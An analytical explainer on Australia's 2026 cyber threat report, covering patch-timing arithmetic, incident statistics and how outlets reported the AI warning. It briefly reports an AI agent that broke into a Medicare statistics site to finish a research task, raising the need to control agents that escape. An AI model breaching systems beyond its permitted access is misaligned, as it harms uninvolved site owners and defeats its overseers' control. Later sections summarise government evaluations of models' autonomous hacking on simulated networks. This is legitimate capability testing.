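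Suppose first that exploits arrive 20 days after a flaw becomes public. The firm is exposed only to flaws that it leaves unpatched for longer than that, which are the third that appear in the first 10 days of the cycle. Their exposure ranges from 10 days for a flaw at the very start of the cycle to almost none for one on the tenth day, for an average of 5 days. The average over all flaws, including the two-thirds patched in time, is 1.7 days.

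Now suppose that exploits arrive on day 2. Flaws from the first 28 days of the cycle, which are 93% of the total, then leave the firm exposed for up to 28 days. The average exposure is 14 days for these flaws and 13 days for all flaws.

The share of flaws that leave the firm exposed has nearly tripled, but the average time exposed has grown almost eightfold, because faster exploits make more flaws dangerous and keep each one dangerous for longer. If the firm patches every *P* days and exploits arrive after *T* days, with *T* smaller than *P*, the share of flaws that leave it exposed is (*P* − *T*)/*P*. The average time exposed over all flaws is (*P* − *T*)²/(2*P*), so it rises with the square of *P* − *T*.

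The same formulas show what the firm gains by patching more often. Each cell gives the share of flaws that leave it exposed, followed by the average time exposed over all flaws:

| The firm patches | Exploit after 60 days | Exploit after 20 days | Exploit after 2 days | Exploit after 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | None | 33%, 1.7 days | 93%, 13.1 days | 99%, 14.8 days |
| Every 7 days | None | None | 71%, 1.8 days | 96%, 3.3 days |
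| Every day | None | None | None | 75%, 0.3 days |

When exploits took months to arrive, a firm that patched monthly always patched in time. If they arrive after two days, patching weekly brings the firm's average exposure back to about what it was in the 20-day case, and patching daily removes it. This is the reasoning behind the "patch every day mentality" that ASD recommended in April.

The most worrying part of the agency's claim is the phrase "sometimes only hours". If exploits arrive within hours, even a firm that patches daily is exposed to most flaws for several hours. It has to assume that some attackers will get in before it can patch, and it needs other barriers to limit what they can reach.

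Frequent patching also disrupts services, because installing a patch often means restarting a system or taking it offline. Bradshaw said organisations must put the security of their systems ahead of their availability. She warned that the public would need to get used to frequent outages as organisations updated their software and responded to attacks, The Queenslander reported.

The example is simplified. Attackers never exploit many of the flaws that become public, and a firm exposed for 13 days may not be attacked in that time. The claim about scale matters here because if AI lets an attacker try an exploit on far more organisations at once, each day of exposure becomes more dangerous, so greater speed and greater scale multiply each other's effect.

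Three common situations fall outside the example. Legacy products no longer get patches, so once an exploit for one exists, the owners stay exposed until they replace the product or cut it off from attackers. Attackers can also find a flaw before the software's maker knows of it, so there is no patch to install. Marles's first claim, that attackers find vulnerabilities faster, matters most in this second situation. Finally, an attacker who signs in with a stolen password does not need a software flaw.

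### Scams and phishing

The Australian Signals Directorate's fourth claim was about phishing, a common source of stolen passwords. In its announcement of the report, the agency wrote that AI was making cyberattacks, scams and phishing attempts "more efficient, effective and convincing".

These are three different improvements. A scammer becomes more efficient by sending the same number of messages with less work. The messages are more convincing if they are harder to tell from real ones, and more effective if a larger share of recipients hand over money or a password. AI almost certainly makes scammers more efficient, since anyone with a chatbot can produce fluent, personalised messages in seconds. It plausibly makes their messages more convincing for the same reason, especially if the scammers write poor English.

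It is harder to know whether scams have become more effective. People may grow more suspicious as convincing fakes become common, and banks and email providers use AI to block them. A rise in the number of victims would not show that scams are more effective, because scammers could get more victims by sending more messages. The useful measure is the number of victims per thousand messages, which the agency's announcement does not give.

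This was also the least new of the claims. The previous edition had already covered AI-made fakes and phishing, and the agency had changed its emphasis more than its assessment.

### New threats, or none?

Marles wrote that "new threats have emerged" from AI agents and model testing. ASD acknowledged in the same publication that AI has "not introduced new cyber threats". These statements appear to contradict each other.

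They can both be true if "threat" means something different in each. ASD wrote in its April note that AI "does not introduce novel tactics or techniques", and its sentence in the October report looks like a shorter version of the same judgement. On that reading, a threat is a method of attack, such as phishing, guessing passwords or exploiting a flaw in a web server. The OpenAI agent that got into the Medicare statistics site used familiar methods of this kind.

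Marles was writing about where an attack comes from. Security specialists usually sort attackers by what they want: spies want secrets, criminals want money and activists want attention. This helps an organisation estimate who is likely to attack it. An agent that breaks into a website because this helps it finish an ordinary research task fits none of these groups. Even if the agent uses only known techniques, such an attack is new in a way that matters to defenders, because the agent's makers did not choose the target and the agent might attack a site with nothing worth stealing as readily as a bank.

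A second possible explanation, though a weaker one, is that the agency finished its assessment before the new threats emerged. Its chapters cover the year to June 2026, while Marles referred to "recent weeks", and AAP reported that the annual update did not cover the OpenAI agent's breach or the flaws in PHP. But the agency knew about both the agent's breach and the Hugging Face test by the time the report came out. The agent reached the Medicare site on 19 June, within the reporting year, and ASD published its note on the test in July.

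The explanation from the two meanings is better, and it also explains the advice that follows from each statement. If the methods are old, the defences against them still work and organisations should get on with using them, which is useful for ASD to tell a small business that feels helpless against AI. Those defences are still necessary if the source is new, but someone, mainly AI companies and governments, must also control the agents and tell victims quickly when one escapes.

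Because of the two sentences, readers can quote the report to support either view. ASD could have avoided the confusion by writing "techniques" again, as it did in April.

### Hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea

AFP began its article in The Straits Times by saying that foreign governments were using AI against computer networks and critical infrastructure. The passages it quoted from the report are more cautiously worded. ASD wrote that state-sponsored actors "continued to target Australian organisations", mainly to get sensitive or non-public information. Their targets included critical infrastructure, private businesses and individuals, as well as government networks.

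These sentences are chiefly about espionage and do not mention AI. The word "continued" describes an existing problem. ASD did connect AI with both state-sponsored hackers and criminals elsewhere, in the passage about attacks at "greater scale than ever before", but as far as AFP's account shows, it did not name a country there.

AFP also said the report described recent attacks on "Australia or its allies" by hackers "linked to" China, Russia and North Korea. The "or" means that some of these groups may have attacked only an ally, and "linked to" can include groups that a government protects or encourages but does not direct.

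The accounts by AFP, AAP in The Queenslander, Xinhua and Martin contain no case in which a named group from China, Russia or North Korea used AI against an Australian target. Such attacks may well have happened, but these statements, even taken together, do not show that they did.

There are innocent reasons why the agency might not publish such a case. It could lose a source by revealing how it knows what a foreign intelligence service is doing. It may also not know whether an attacker used AI, because the code recorded on a victim's computer can look much the same whether a person or a model wrote it. The company that runs the model is better placed to know, because it can see what its users ask for, but it can't see this when attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines.

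AI probably does not help every state-sponsored group in the same way either. A spy who wants one ministry's files gains a lot from exploiting a new flaw before the ministry patches it, but less from being able to attack ten thousand other organisations on the same day. Criminals who will take money from anyone gain from both. The claim about scale therefore fits criminals better, although the press accounts gave more prominence to the foreign governments.

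### ASD's own use of AI, and Marles's remarks

According to AFP, ASD also said that rapidly advancing models could be of huge benefit if people harnessed them for good, and it had used some AI tools to compile the report. AFP did not name the tools or the tasks. Compiling could mean anything from tidying up prose to sorting thousands of cybercrime reports, where a mistake could change a published total.

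Using AI to write a warning about AI is consistent with the agency's position. In July, ASD had encouraged network defenders to adopt AI agents. Marles made a similar point in the foreword, writing that Australia had to weigh AI's potential benefits against its dangers to adopt it successfully, Xinhua reported.

Marles was plainer with reporters that day. "AI is here and it's real. People need to engage," he said, according to an AFP article in The Straits Times. He said there was "no turning the clock back". He repeated that malicious actors were using AI to find vulnerabilities, and urged Australians to update their computers and "harden their systems", which means removing weaknesses such as unused programs and unsafe settings.

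In the quoted remarks, Marles said that attackers use AI to find flaws, and he repeated advice that ASD had been giving since long before it was concerned about AI. He did not call anything unprecedented or mention the agents.

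## The report's figures and cases, and what they show about AI

ASD published its claims about AI alongside statistics for the year to 30 June 2026. None of the main totals separates attacks that involved AI from those that did not. AI may still have affected the totals, but finding out requires comparing them with the previous year's and considering what else could have caused each change.

### The figures for 2024-25 and 2025-26

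Xinhua reported the number of incidents in both years and how many affected each of three groups of victims. Subtracting these from the total leaves the incidents that affected smaller organisations and members of the public. The Australian Signals Directorate provided the counts of notifications and cybercrime reports. Insurance Business' *AI will make cyber outages inevitable* (2026) reported that medium-sized firms lost 45% more per attack in 2025-26, which implies an average loss of about A$141,000.

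| Measure | 2024-25 | 2025-26 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 1,253 | 1,524 | Up 22% |
| Incidents: federal government, critical infrastructure | 461 | 576 | Up 25% |
| Incidents: state government, research bodies, large organisations, supply chains | 352 | 383 | Up 9% |
| Incidents: national security, systems of national significance | 50 | 23 | Down 54% |
| Incidents: smaller organisations and the public (by subtraction) | 390 | 542 | Up 39% |
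| Extensive compromises of federal government or critical infrastructure | At most 2 | 1 | Level or down |
| Notifications | Over 1,700 | Over 4,400 | Up almost 80%, according to ASD |
| Cybercrime reports | Over 84,700 | Over 82,000 | Down 3% |
| Average loss per report, medium-sized business | $97,200 | About $141,000 | Up 45% |

Incidents affecting national security or the most important infrastructure fell by more than half, and people filed slightly fewer cybercrime reports. The agency gave the average rate as one report every six minutes, the same figure as the year before.

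### Why the number of incidents rose

The ACSC responded to 271 more incidents than in 2024-25. Smaller organisations and the public account for 152 of the extra incidents, and federal bodies and critical infrastructure account for 115. Incidents also rose in the state government and large-organisation group, but a fall in national security incidents offset nearly all of that group's rise.

According to Martin, ASD wrote that the rise "likely" reflected "improved cyber security awareness and reporting culture". It did not attribute the rise to AI. The ACSC can only count what it hears about or finds, so its total can grow even if attackers are no more active than before.

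A modest change in reporting would be enough to produce the recorded increase, even if the number of incidents stayed the same. If 5,000 incidents happened every year and the ACSC learned of 25% of them one year and 30.5% the next, its count would rise from 1,250 to 1,525. These numbers are invented because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported, but the resulting 22% rise almost exactly matches the real one.

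Reporting probably did improve. The mandatory ransomware reporting scheme was in force for only the last month of 2024-25, but for all of 2025-26. Only about a third of federal bodies had been reporting at least half of their incidents, so fuller reporting by a few large departments could also have added many incidents to the federal group.

The ACSC also found more incidents itself. Martin reported that its warnings helped victims identify more than 360 incidents in 2025-26, which is nearly a quarter of the total if the ACSC included them all in it. In 2024-25, it sent about 1,700 warnings and confirmed a compromise after just over 12% of them, or about 200. The two measures may not be comparable, because an incident doesn't have to involve a compromise. If they are, the agency's warnings could explain more than half of the rise in incidents.

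One kind of attack can also change the total considerably. The Australian Signals Directorate reported 11% more incidents in 2024-25 than the year before, an increase of roughly 125. Incidents involving denial-of-service attacks rose from around 50 to more than 200, so by these figures all other incidents combined fell slightly. Ransomware featured in 11% of incidents, the same share as the year before.

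AI could still account for part of the increase in 2025-26. If it lets attackers try an exploit on many more targets, small organisations should suffer many of the extra incidents, because there are many of them and few have security staff. Incidents did rise fastest among them, but the same pattern would appear if small organisations had become more willing to ask for help or if the ACSC had warned more of them.

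The annual totals are compatible with either explanation, but monthly figures by method of attack would help to separate them. A jump in exploited vulnerabilities after April 2026, when researchers began reproducing Mythos's methods with cheap models, would favour the AI explanation, while a steady rise in every kind of incident from July 2025 would be consistent with improved reporting.

### The most serious incidents

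Incidents in the national security group fell from 50 to 23, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that attackers simply became more capable everywhere. If the incidents were independent of one another, the fall is too large to be chance. But they may not have been independent, since one campaign against several related bodies can produce a cluster of incidents in one year and none in the next.

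These bodies may also have defended themselves better, or the attackers may have become harder to detect. A skilled spy who uses AI to avoid notice would lower the count. The fall is therefore weak evidence against a growing threat to national security, but it can't support the claim that the threat grew.

None of the 1,524 incidents denied anyone the use of essential systems, Xinhua reported. The ACSC classed 40 of them, about 1 in 38, as extensive compromises. One of the 40 affected the federal government or critical infrastructure and was rated C2. There were two C2 incidents of any kind the year before, so the number of such compromises did not grow.

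*Labor's Complacency Leaves Aussies Exposed Online*, an opposition press release by Ley, Taylor and Duniam that apparently concerns the 2024-25 report, cited nine organisations that had suffered extensive compromise. Those nine were all in the federal, critical infrastructure, state government and large-organisation groups, whereas the 40 seem to come from every group, including small firms and households. The two figures therefore don't show that extensive compromises quadrupled.

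The published figures give no sign of an increase in deep intrusions into well-defended networks, which one might expect if AI had made attacks much more sophisticated. However, the figures are better at showing how much damage attacks did than how much effort went into them, and they would not include any intrusion that nobody had discovered by June.

### Warnings from declassified intelligence

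Notifications rose more than any other total, but they are the weakest evidence about AI because they measure the ACSC's own activity. The ACSC sends more of them if attackers become more active, but also if it hires staff, scans more of the internet or gets permission to release more of what it knows.

Martin reported that ASD used declassified intelligence in more than 1,100 warnings in 2025-26, over half of those it sent to individual organisations. ASD cannot share secret material until it has cleared it for disclosure, so the number of warnings can rise when ASD clears more material, even if the number of attacks stays the same.

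In 2023, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told Martin's news organisation about its scheme for warning organisations under attack by ransomware gangs. Only about 2% of the organisations it detected under attack ultimately received a warning. An agency in that position could double its warnings by reaching 4%, even if the gangs' activity did not change.

Some of the British warnings arrived after the attackers had already deployed their ransomware, and some recipients assumed the warning was itself a scam. ASD seems to face similar distrust, since it advises anyone who doubts a call to ring its hotline and quote the reference number. It has not said how many recipients acted on its warnings or how many attacks the warnings prevented, so the total doesn't measure how much good they did.

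### The missing 740 notifications

The increase of almost 80% does not match the figure the Australian Signals Directorate published a year earlier. If notifications rose 80% to 4,400, the previous year's total was about 2,440. But the agency wrote in its 2024-25 report that it had notified entities "more than 1,700 times". A rise from 1,700 to 4,400 would be 159%.

The most likely explanation is that ASD changed what it counts. Martin said the new total combines more than 2,200 individual notifications with collective notifications to more than 2,100 entities. ASD counts collective notifications by recipient, so a single notice to 300 organisations adds 300 to the total. The 2024-25 report did not explain what its total of 1,700 included.

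Suppose the 1,700 were all individual notifications, and ASD later added the recipients of collective notices to compare the years fairly. About 740 organisations would then have received collective notices in 2024-25. On this reading, individual warnings rose by roughly 30% in 2025-26, while the number of organisations receiving collective notices almost tripled. Most of the headline increase would come from messages that ASD sent to many organisations at once.

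If ASD recalculated the 2024-25 total, it did not do so by adding the organisations that received its notices about indicators of compromise, which are traces an attacker leaves behind, such as a suspicious file or internet address. ASD counted these notices separately in the earlier report. It sent around 11,000 of them to approximately 2,160 organisations, which is close to the 2,100 in the new total. But adding 2,160 to 1,700 gives 3,860, and the rise to 4,400 would then be only 14%.

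ASD may instead have found notifications that it left out of the first count, but 740 would be a very large omission. It may also have miscalculated the percentage. The published figures don't show which explanation is correct. A chart that includes both 1,700 and 4,400 probably compares two different things, and it is safer to quote the 80% as the agency's own calculation than as a measured trend.

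### Cybercrime reports

Reports to ReportCyber have fallen for three years in a row, while chatbots and image generators became cheap and common. The latest total was about 2,700 lower than in 2024-25. The 2023-24 total was 87,400, down 7% on the year before, according to Insurance News' *Cyberattack data reveals ‘persistent and disruptive’ threat*. The article describes these as commercial cybercrimes, but the number matches the combined total for individuals and businesses derived from ASD's later figures.

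The gradual decline in official reports is not strong evidence against a wave of AI-enabled crime, because people don't report most crimes. For *Cybercrime in Australia 2025*, the Australian Institute of Criminology, a government research body, surveyed people directly, including those who had never contacted the authorities. It found that most cybercrime still goes unreported to police and ReportCyber. The share of respondents who had fallen victim to online fraud and scams rose between 2024 and 2025, while official reports declined.

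The survey is better evidence than the reports, and it is consistent with ASD's claim about scams, but it does not identify AI as the cause. For the second year running, fewer respondents said they were using various online safety strategies, which could have made them easier to deceive. But fewer respondents also took part in risky online activities or had unsafe habits such as sharing passwords. The scams reached more people, while the harm to each victim remained steady.

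Small and medium-sized businesses fared somewhat worse. A larger share of their operators told the Australian Institute of Criminology that cybercrime had affected their staff or caused legal or regulatory problems. These responses support what the loss figures suggest, that attacks on businesses became more costly, but they don't measure the change in dollars.

### Average losses

The 45% rise for medium-sized businesses follows years of similarly large swings in the averages. The figures for 2023-24 come from Insurance News and those for 2024-25 from the Australian Signals Directorate. The figures in the 2022-23 column are calculated from the following year's percentage changes.

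| Size of business | 2022-23 (calculated) | 2023-24 | 2024-25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | About $46,000 | $49,600 | $56,600 |
| Medium-sized | About $97,000 | $62,800 | $97,200 |
| Large | About $71,000 | $63,600 | $202,700 |

The average loss for medium-sized firms fell by 35% and then rose by 55%, back to where it started. The average for large firms more than tripled in 2024-25, a year in which ASD treated AI as a minor subject. Losses for small businesses, which file most of the business reports, have climbed fairly steadily.

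The larger firms' averages swing because a few huge losses can dominate them. If 100 medium-sized firms report losses averaging $97,200, an extra $4.4 million loss at one of them would raise the average by 45%, even though the other 99 are no worse off. The median, which is the loss of the firm in the middle when all are ranked by loss, would hardly move. Victims also estimate their own losses, and those who have lost a lot may be more likely to file a report.

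AI could plausibly make attacks more costly for victims, for example by helping criminals find the most damaging documents in a stolen archive or write a more convincing false invoice. The increase for medium-sized firms is consistent with that, but it would be stronger evidence if the averages had been stable beforehand or if ASD had compared losses from attacks with and without AI.

### Akira and the SonicWall devices

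The report's cases could in principle show how attackers worked, which the totals can't, because an investigator may learn this by following one attack closely. Martin described three of the cases, but he chose them for an article about sharing information with the agency, so they are not a representative sample of the year's attacks.

The earliest two cases date from August 2025. In one, the ransomware group Akira was attacking Australian organisations, and several victims gave ASD technical evidence from their networks. A single victim often cannot tell how an intruder got in, but when several report, investigators can look for something their networks have in common. In this case, the evidence pointed to a known vulnerability in equipment from SonicWall, a maker of firewalls and remote-access devices.

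ASD then searched for others at risk and identified almost 1,000 potentially vulnerable devices and around 40 potentially vulnerable Australian organisations, many of which ran critical infrastructure. These figures count possible targets of Akira, not confirmed victims. The agency published an alert and said that the attacks declined afterwards. The alert may well have caused the decline by prompting people to patch, but ransomware groups also move on to other products and countries for their own reasons.

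Martin's account does not mention Akira using AI. The group did not need AI to find the flaw, which was already known, and the attacks happened eight months before Anthropic announced Mythos. Akira could have used an earlier model to write code or ransom notes. But the case is mainly about owners who had not secured their equipment against a known problem, and it would have fit equally well in a report from before the AI boom.

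### The cPanel alert

The second case, which involved cPanel, is a more promising sign of AI use because it happened in May 2026, a month after ASD's first notes on frontier models. cPanel is software that lets web hosting customers manage their websites. One hosting server can hold many customers' sites, so an attacker who takes control of it may reach all of them.

ASD alerted 340 organisations to flaws in cPanel, and Martin said the alert "resulted in more than 60 confirmed incidents". More than one in six recipients therefore found something the ACSC counted as an incident. If the yearly totals include this alert, the rate for the agency's other warnings was about 7%. The alert's higher rate suggests that attackers were already targeting cPanel users when ASD sent it, although some of the incidents may have been failed attempts.

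One would expect this if defenders had only days or hours to patch, but also if the organisations had ignored an available patch for months. To tell which happened, one would need the date each flaw became public and the date of the first attack, and Martin gives neither. He also does not report that anyone used AI to find the flaws or write the exploits.

The case is more useful for understanding the statistics. ASD sent one alert to 340 organisations, which could be counted as one warning or 340. Because ASD asked those organisations to look, it learned of incidents equal in number to more than a fifth of the year's increase.

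### The callers who impersonated a bank employee

Also in August 2025, callers twice rang a bank's help desk and pretended to be an employee in Melbourne. They gave the employee's real staff ID number and used it to obtain colleagues' names, job titles and corporate phone numbers. A criminal can use such details to make the next call or email much more believable. Investigators traced the calls to Hong Kong, but Martin wrote that ASD did not identify the people behind them.

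Nothing in Martin's account indicates that these callers used AI. They were "manipulative, confrontational, and aggressive", and background voices suggested "a call centre or office environment". AI could imitate all of this, but people in a busy room are the simpler explanation. Voice phishing, the use of phone calls to trick people into giving up information, is still an obvious use for AI, because software can imitate a particular person's voice from a recording. ASD had warned about fake voices in its previous report.

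ASD played a small part in this case. It received the bank's report and published the episode as a lesson for others, but Martin does not describe any operation to stop the callers. The bank reported the calls because it had seen media coverage of similar attacks. Without that coverage, it might have dealt with them privately and never told ASD.

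## How news organisations reported the warning

On 27 October, Agence France-Presse (AFP), the French news agency, covered the threat report in an article that news organisations in several countries published. The Straits Times in Singapore, Deccan Chronicle in India, The Express Tribune in Pakistan, Digital Journal in Canada and the website of the South African broadcaster eNCA all ran it under the headline "Australia warns of 'unprecedented' AI threat". News organisations subscribe to agencies such as AFP and often publish their articles with few changes, so readers in different countries can see the same opening sentence.

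### What each account led with

The Queenslander published AAP's article at 2:37 am Brisbane time, more than seven hours before Digital Journal posted AFP's. AAP had probably seen the report under embargo. The article's headline was about outages, and its first sentence named outdated technology and a lack of basic digital safety skills as the greatest threats to national cyber security before mentioning that AI was increasing attacks. AAP also reported ASD's mundane explanation for the large rise in losses at medium-sized businesses, which was that senior IT executives are beyond the reach of smaller operators.

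Xinhua, China's state news agency, led on the number of incidents. Its headline referred to "incident responses", which is exactly what the ACSC counts.

Martin wrote for The Record, a news site owned by the security company Recorded Future. He opened with the warnings that ASD had based on declassified intelligence and left AI until the end.

Two smaller outlets concentrated on what AI might do next. EconoTimes' *Australia Says AI Could Shorten the Time Needed to Exploit Cyber Flaws* (2026) presented its main claim as a possibility. Paganini (2026), in *Australia's Cyber Spy Chief*, told readers of the website Security Affairs to expect more disruption. The article's summary line attributed this disruption to attackers, but Bradshaw had expected some of the outages to come from organisations updating their own software.

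| Account | Led with | Official quoted on AI | Used "unprecedented" | Figure for incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFP | AI as a threat in the hands of foreign governments | Marles | Yes | None |
| AAP | Outdated technology and poor skills | Bradshaw | No | About 1,500, up 36% in five years |
| Xinhua | The rise in incidents | Marles | Yes | 1,524, up 21.6% |
| Martin | Declassified intelligence | Marles | Yes | Up 20% |
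| EconoTimes | AI making flaws easier to find and use | None | No | 1,524, up 20% |

The three accounts that used the word "unprecedented" all quoted Marles's foreword. The other two relied on Bradshaw or on the agency's own chapters, and described the danger from AI without using the word. This is further evidence that the word came from the minister.

### From the scale of exploitation to the threat itself

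The word's meaning changed within AFP's article. The table traces the word from the foreword to the Singapore version's page title, which appears in search results and browser tabs.

| Where | Wording | What is unprecedented | Who is said to have said it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marles's foreword | "unprecedented scale, speed and sophistication" | How attackers exploit vulnerabilities | Marles |
| AFP, fourth paragraph | The same | The same | The report |
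| Photo caption at eNCA | "at an unprecedented scale" | The scale of attacks | Australia |
| AFP, first paragraph | An "unprecedented" threat | The threat from AI | The agency |
| AFP, headline | "'unprecedented' AI threat" | The threat from AI | Australia |
| Page title at The Straits Times | "unprecedented AI cyber threat" | The threat from AI | Australia, with no quotation marks around the word |

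The first change, attributing the sentence to the report instead of the minister, is minor. AFP introduced the sentence with "the report read", which is literally correct because the foreword is part of the report. But a reader would take the sentence for a finding by intelligence analysts, when an elected politician had signed the foreword. Martin and Xinhua avoided this problem by naming Marles.

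AFP made a larger change by applying the word to the threat instead of the scale of exploitation. A one-word quotation makes this easy, because it shows that someone used the word but not what it described. Readers could find the difference by comparing the article's first and fourth paragraphs, but nothing in the article prompted them to, and people who saw only the headline could not make the comparison.

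In a short, accurate caption, eNCA reported that AI was helping state actors and criminals to launch attacks "at an unprecedented scale". It left out speed and sophistication but kept "unprecedented" as a description of scale. It also included criminals, whom AFP left out of its first sentence and mentioned in its third.

The Straits Times page also carries an AI-generated summary, which repeats the agency's supposed verdict on the threat. AFP wrote that hackers linked to three countries had targeted "Australia or its allies", but the summary changed this to "Australia and allies", which wrongly suggests that the groups attacked both.

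The European broadcaster Euronews wrote its own explainer and stayed closer to the foreword. Its headline, *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI-powered cyberattacks. Here’s what’s driving them* (2026), applied "unprecedented" to the attacks, but the line below it did not use the word. There, Euronews wrote that AI was helping criminals and state-backed hackers "exploit vulnerabilities faster", which is nearly what Marles and the agency had both written.

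The English page links to versions in twelve other languages, and some translators changed the headline's punctuation. The Hungarian version, Euronews' *Ausztrália „példátlan” MI-alapú kibertámadásokra figyelmeztet* (2026), keeps the quotation marks around the word for "unprecedented". The German version, Euronews' *Australien warnt vor beispiellosen KI-Cyberangriffen* (2026), and the Spanish version, Euronews' *Australia alerta de ciberataques sin precedentes por la IA* (2026), drop them. All three headlines still present the claim as Australia's warning, but readers of the German and Spanish headlines can't tell that "unprecedented" is a quotation.

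Euronews' French headline, *L’Australie alerte sur des cyberattaques inédites dopées à l’IA* (2026), goes a little further by calling the attacks "inédites", which can mean unprecedented but also new or never seen before. A French reader could reasonably conclude that AI had produced new kinds of attack, but the agency had written that AI had "not introduced new cyber threats".

### Warnings in place of incidents

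AFP's second shift was from incidents to warnings. It wrote that the report "documented a stark increase in cybersecurity incidents", but its next sentence instead said that warnings had risen 80% to more than 4,400. The article never mentions the 1,524 incidents. Readers of the two sentences would naturally assume that incidents had risen by about 80%, when they had risen by 22%.

ASD sends warnings partly to prevent incidents, so if every warning worked, the number of warnings could rise while the number of incidents fell.

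The Australian Signals Directorate's announcement may have contributed to the confusion. It gave the totals for incidents and then notifications in one sentence, which ended with "almost an 80% increase on last year". It gave no percentage for incidents, so a journalist working quickly from the announcement would have found only one large increase to quote. AFP correctly attached the percentage to notifications, but its preceding sentence misstated what the figure illustrated.

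Subscribers repeated different parts of the passage. The Express Tribune put the 80% rise in its subheading and correctly described it as a rise in warnings. Deccan Chronicle put the "stark increase" in incidents in a photo caption, without a number. The Express Tribune also linked the words "cyber security incidents" to its own article about the OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal, a case that, according to AAP, the annual report did not cover.

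Martin made a similar but smaller mistake when he wrote that ASD saw 20% more "attacks", because the figure counted incidents. But he immediately added the agency's explanation that better awareness and reporting had probably caused the rise, which gave readers a reason not to treat it as a measure of attackers' activity. AFP, AAP and Xinhua left that explanation out.

There is a reasonable case for calling the real increase "stark". AAP reported that incidents had risen 36% in five years, and by that measure about two-thirds of the growth came in the latest year. EconoTimes reported that denial-of-service incidents fell by more than 60%. More than 200 incidents in 2024-25 had involved such attacks, so all other incidents combined must have risen by more than a third.

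EconoTimes also reported that ASD had revised some of its incident classifications in 2025-26, which limits comparisons between categories. Relabelling may therefore explain some of the apparent growth outside denial-of-service attacks. It may also explain some of the fall from 50 to 23 in national security incidents, which Xinhua reported without mentioning any change in the categories. The overall total is safer to compare, although better reporting could explain much of the rise.

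### What AFP got right

Most of the AFP article is accurate. Its quotations from the foreword match those in Martin and Xinhua, and its number of warnings matches the agency's announcement, although AFP left out "almost" before the 80%. AFP was also right that incidents had increased. It reported the agency's view that AI could be of huge benefit and the agency's admission that it had used AI tools on the report itself, neither of which suits an alarmist story.

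The report also supports much of the headline's message. AFP quoted the report's statement that AI had helped criminals and state-sponsored hackers to attack on a "greater scale than ever before". A headline about an unprecedented scale of AI-enabled attacks would therefore have been justified, but describing the "threat" as unprecedented is a stronger claim.

AFP's opening reference to critical infrastructure is harder to defend as a summary of the year. ASD wrote that state-sponsored hackers were targeting such services, but according to EconoTimes, the ACSC responded to 154 incidents involving critical infrastructure, nearly 7% fewer than the year before. That count excludes foreign spies who remain undetected, so it does not show that the danger fell. Still, the published incidents provide no evidence of an AI-driven surge in attacks on power companies and hospitals.

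AFP's article on the annual report mentioned worries about models from OpenAI and Anthropic in the middle and ended with flaws in PHP that AI had discovered less than a week earlier. AFP included both as background and did not claim that they were part of the report. AAP explicitly told its readers that the report did not cover PHP.

### China, Russia and North Korea

Xinhua wrote that "adversaries" were trying to compromise Australian government agencies, businesses and individuals to steal money and information. It did not mention the report's references to hackers linked to China, whom the Australian government counted among those adversaries.

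Xinhua belongs to the Chinese state, which has an obvious interest in not naming the three countries. But the omission alone does not prove a political motive, because AAP, Martin and EconoTimes did not name them either. Of the five accounts, only AFP's did. An editor could have left the hackers' nationalities out of a short article about incident totals for lack of space.

In other respects Xinhua's account was among the most careful. It attributed the sentence about AI to Marles, gave the incident totals for both years and broke them down by type of victim. It was also the only one of the five to report that incidents affecting national security had fallen, and it noted that none of the year's incidents had cut anyone off from essential systems. AFP left out all of these details, which make the report less frightening.

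The Straits Times instead linked the words "state-sponsored hackers" to its earlier article about an Australian spy chief who had accused Chinese hackers of probing networks. The link adds a Chinese example to AFP's general statement about AI, which named no country.

### Which journalists tested the claims about AI

Martin quoted the agency's claim that defenders now have days or hours to patch, then added the most important qualification in the day's coverage, that the report offered no data directly linking AI to faster exploitation. In the same sentence, he included the agency's admission that AI had not introduced new threats. AFP quoted Marles on AI's effects without either qualification.

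EconoTimes also noted that the report does not give the number of incidents that involved AI or attribute the annual increase to it. The article included figures on speed that the four larger accounts left out. The vulnerabilities that ASD tracked were generally exploited within two weeks of the announcement of a patch or another protective measure, and in some cases within two days. EconoTimes is a minor outlet, but its totals agree with Xinhua's, and its count of 362 incident responses that followed ASD's own warnings fits Martin's "more than 360".

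These figures make Martin's criticism more precise. ASD had evidence that attackers often move quickly, but not that AI had made them quicker. "Within two weeks" is also a less dramatic description of the usual case than "days, sometimes only hours", although the two are compatible if the agency meant the fastest attacks.

According to EconoTimes, the agency expected wider use of AI to leave defenders less time over the coming year. The headline's "could" correctly presented this as a forecast, not as a change that had already happened. The article balanced the forecast with the example of a vulnerability that attackers exploited in 2025-26. It had been public since 2008, so the victims had had years to deal with it, whether or not AI helped the attackers.

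None of the five accounts quoted an independent security expert on the report's claims about AI. The journalists relied on the minister, the head of ASD and the report itself, all from the government that issued the warning. Martin and EconoTimes found the gaps by reading the report closely, but an outside specialist could have compared its claims with evidence from other countries and from companies that investigate attacks.

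## Evidence from other agencies and researchers on AI and attacks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. Its results are among the best public evidence of what the models can do, because it doesn't sell them and gives the same tests to models from several companies. AI companies are the main public sources on how attackers have used AI, since they can see some of the misuse of their own products.

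### Claude Mythos on a simulated network

AISI's tests include capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a single system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Mythos succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

A real intrusion requires many such successes in a row, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to work through. The test ASD cited in April used a range called The Last Ones. It has 32 steps, from a first look at a company's network to complete control of it, and AISI estimates they would take a person 20 hours. Mythos finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

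Progress on long attack chains looks sudden because a small gain in reliability at each step can nearly double the number of completed attacks. Suppose that every step has the same chance of success and that one failure ends the attack. A model that gets each step right 96% of the time will complete all 32 steps in about 27% of attempts (0.96³² ≈ 0.27). At 98% per step, it will complete them in about 52%. These figures are only a rough guide, because real models can retry a failed step.

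AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos, tested later, finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With so few attempts, chance alone could explain the difference. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is stronger evidence of progress because no model had finished it before.

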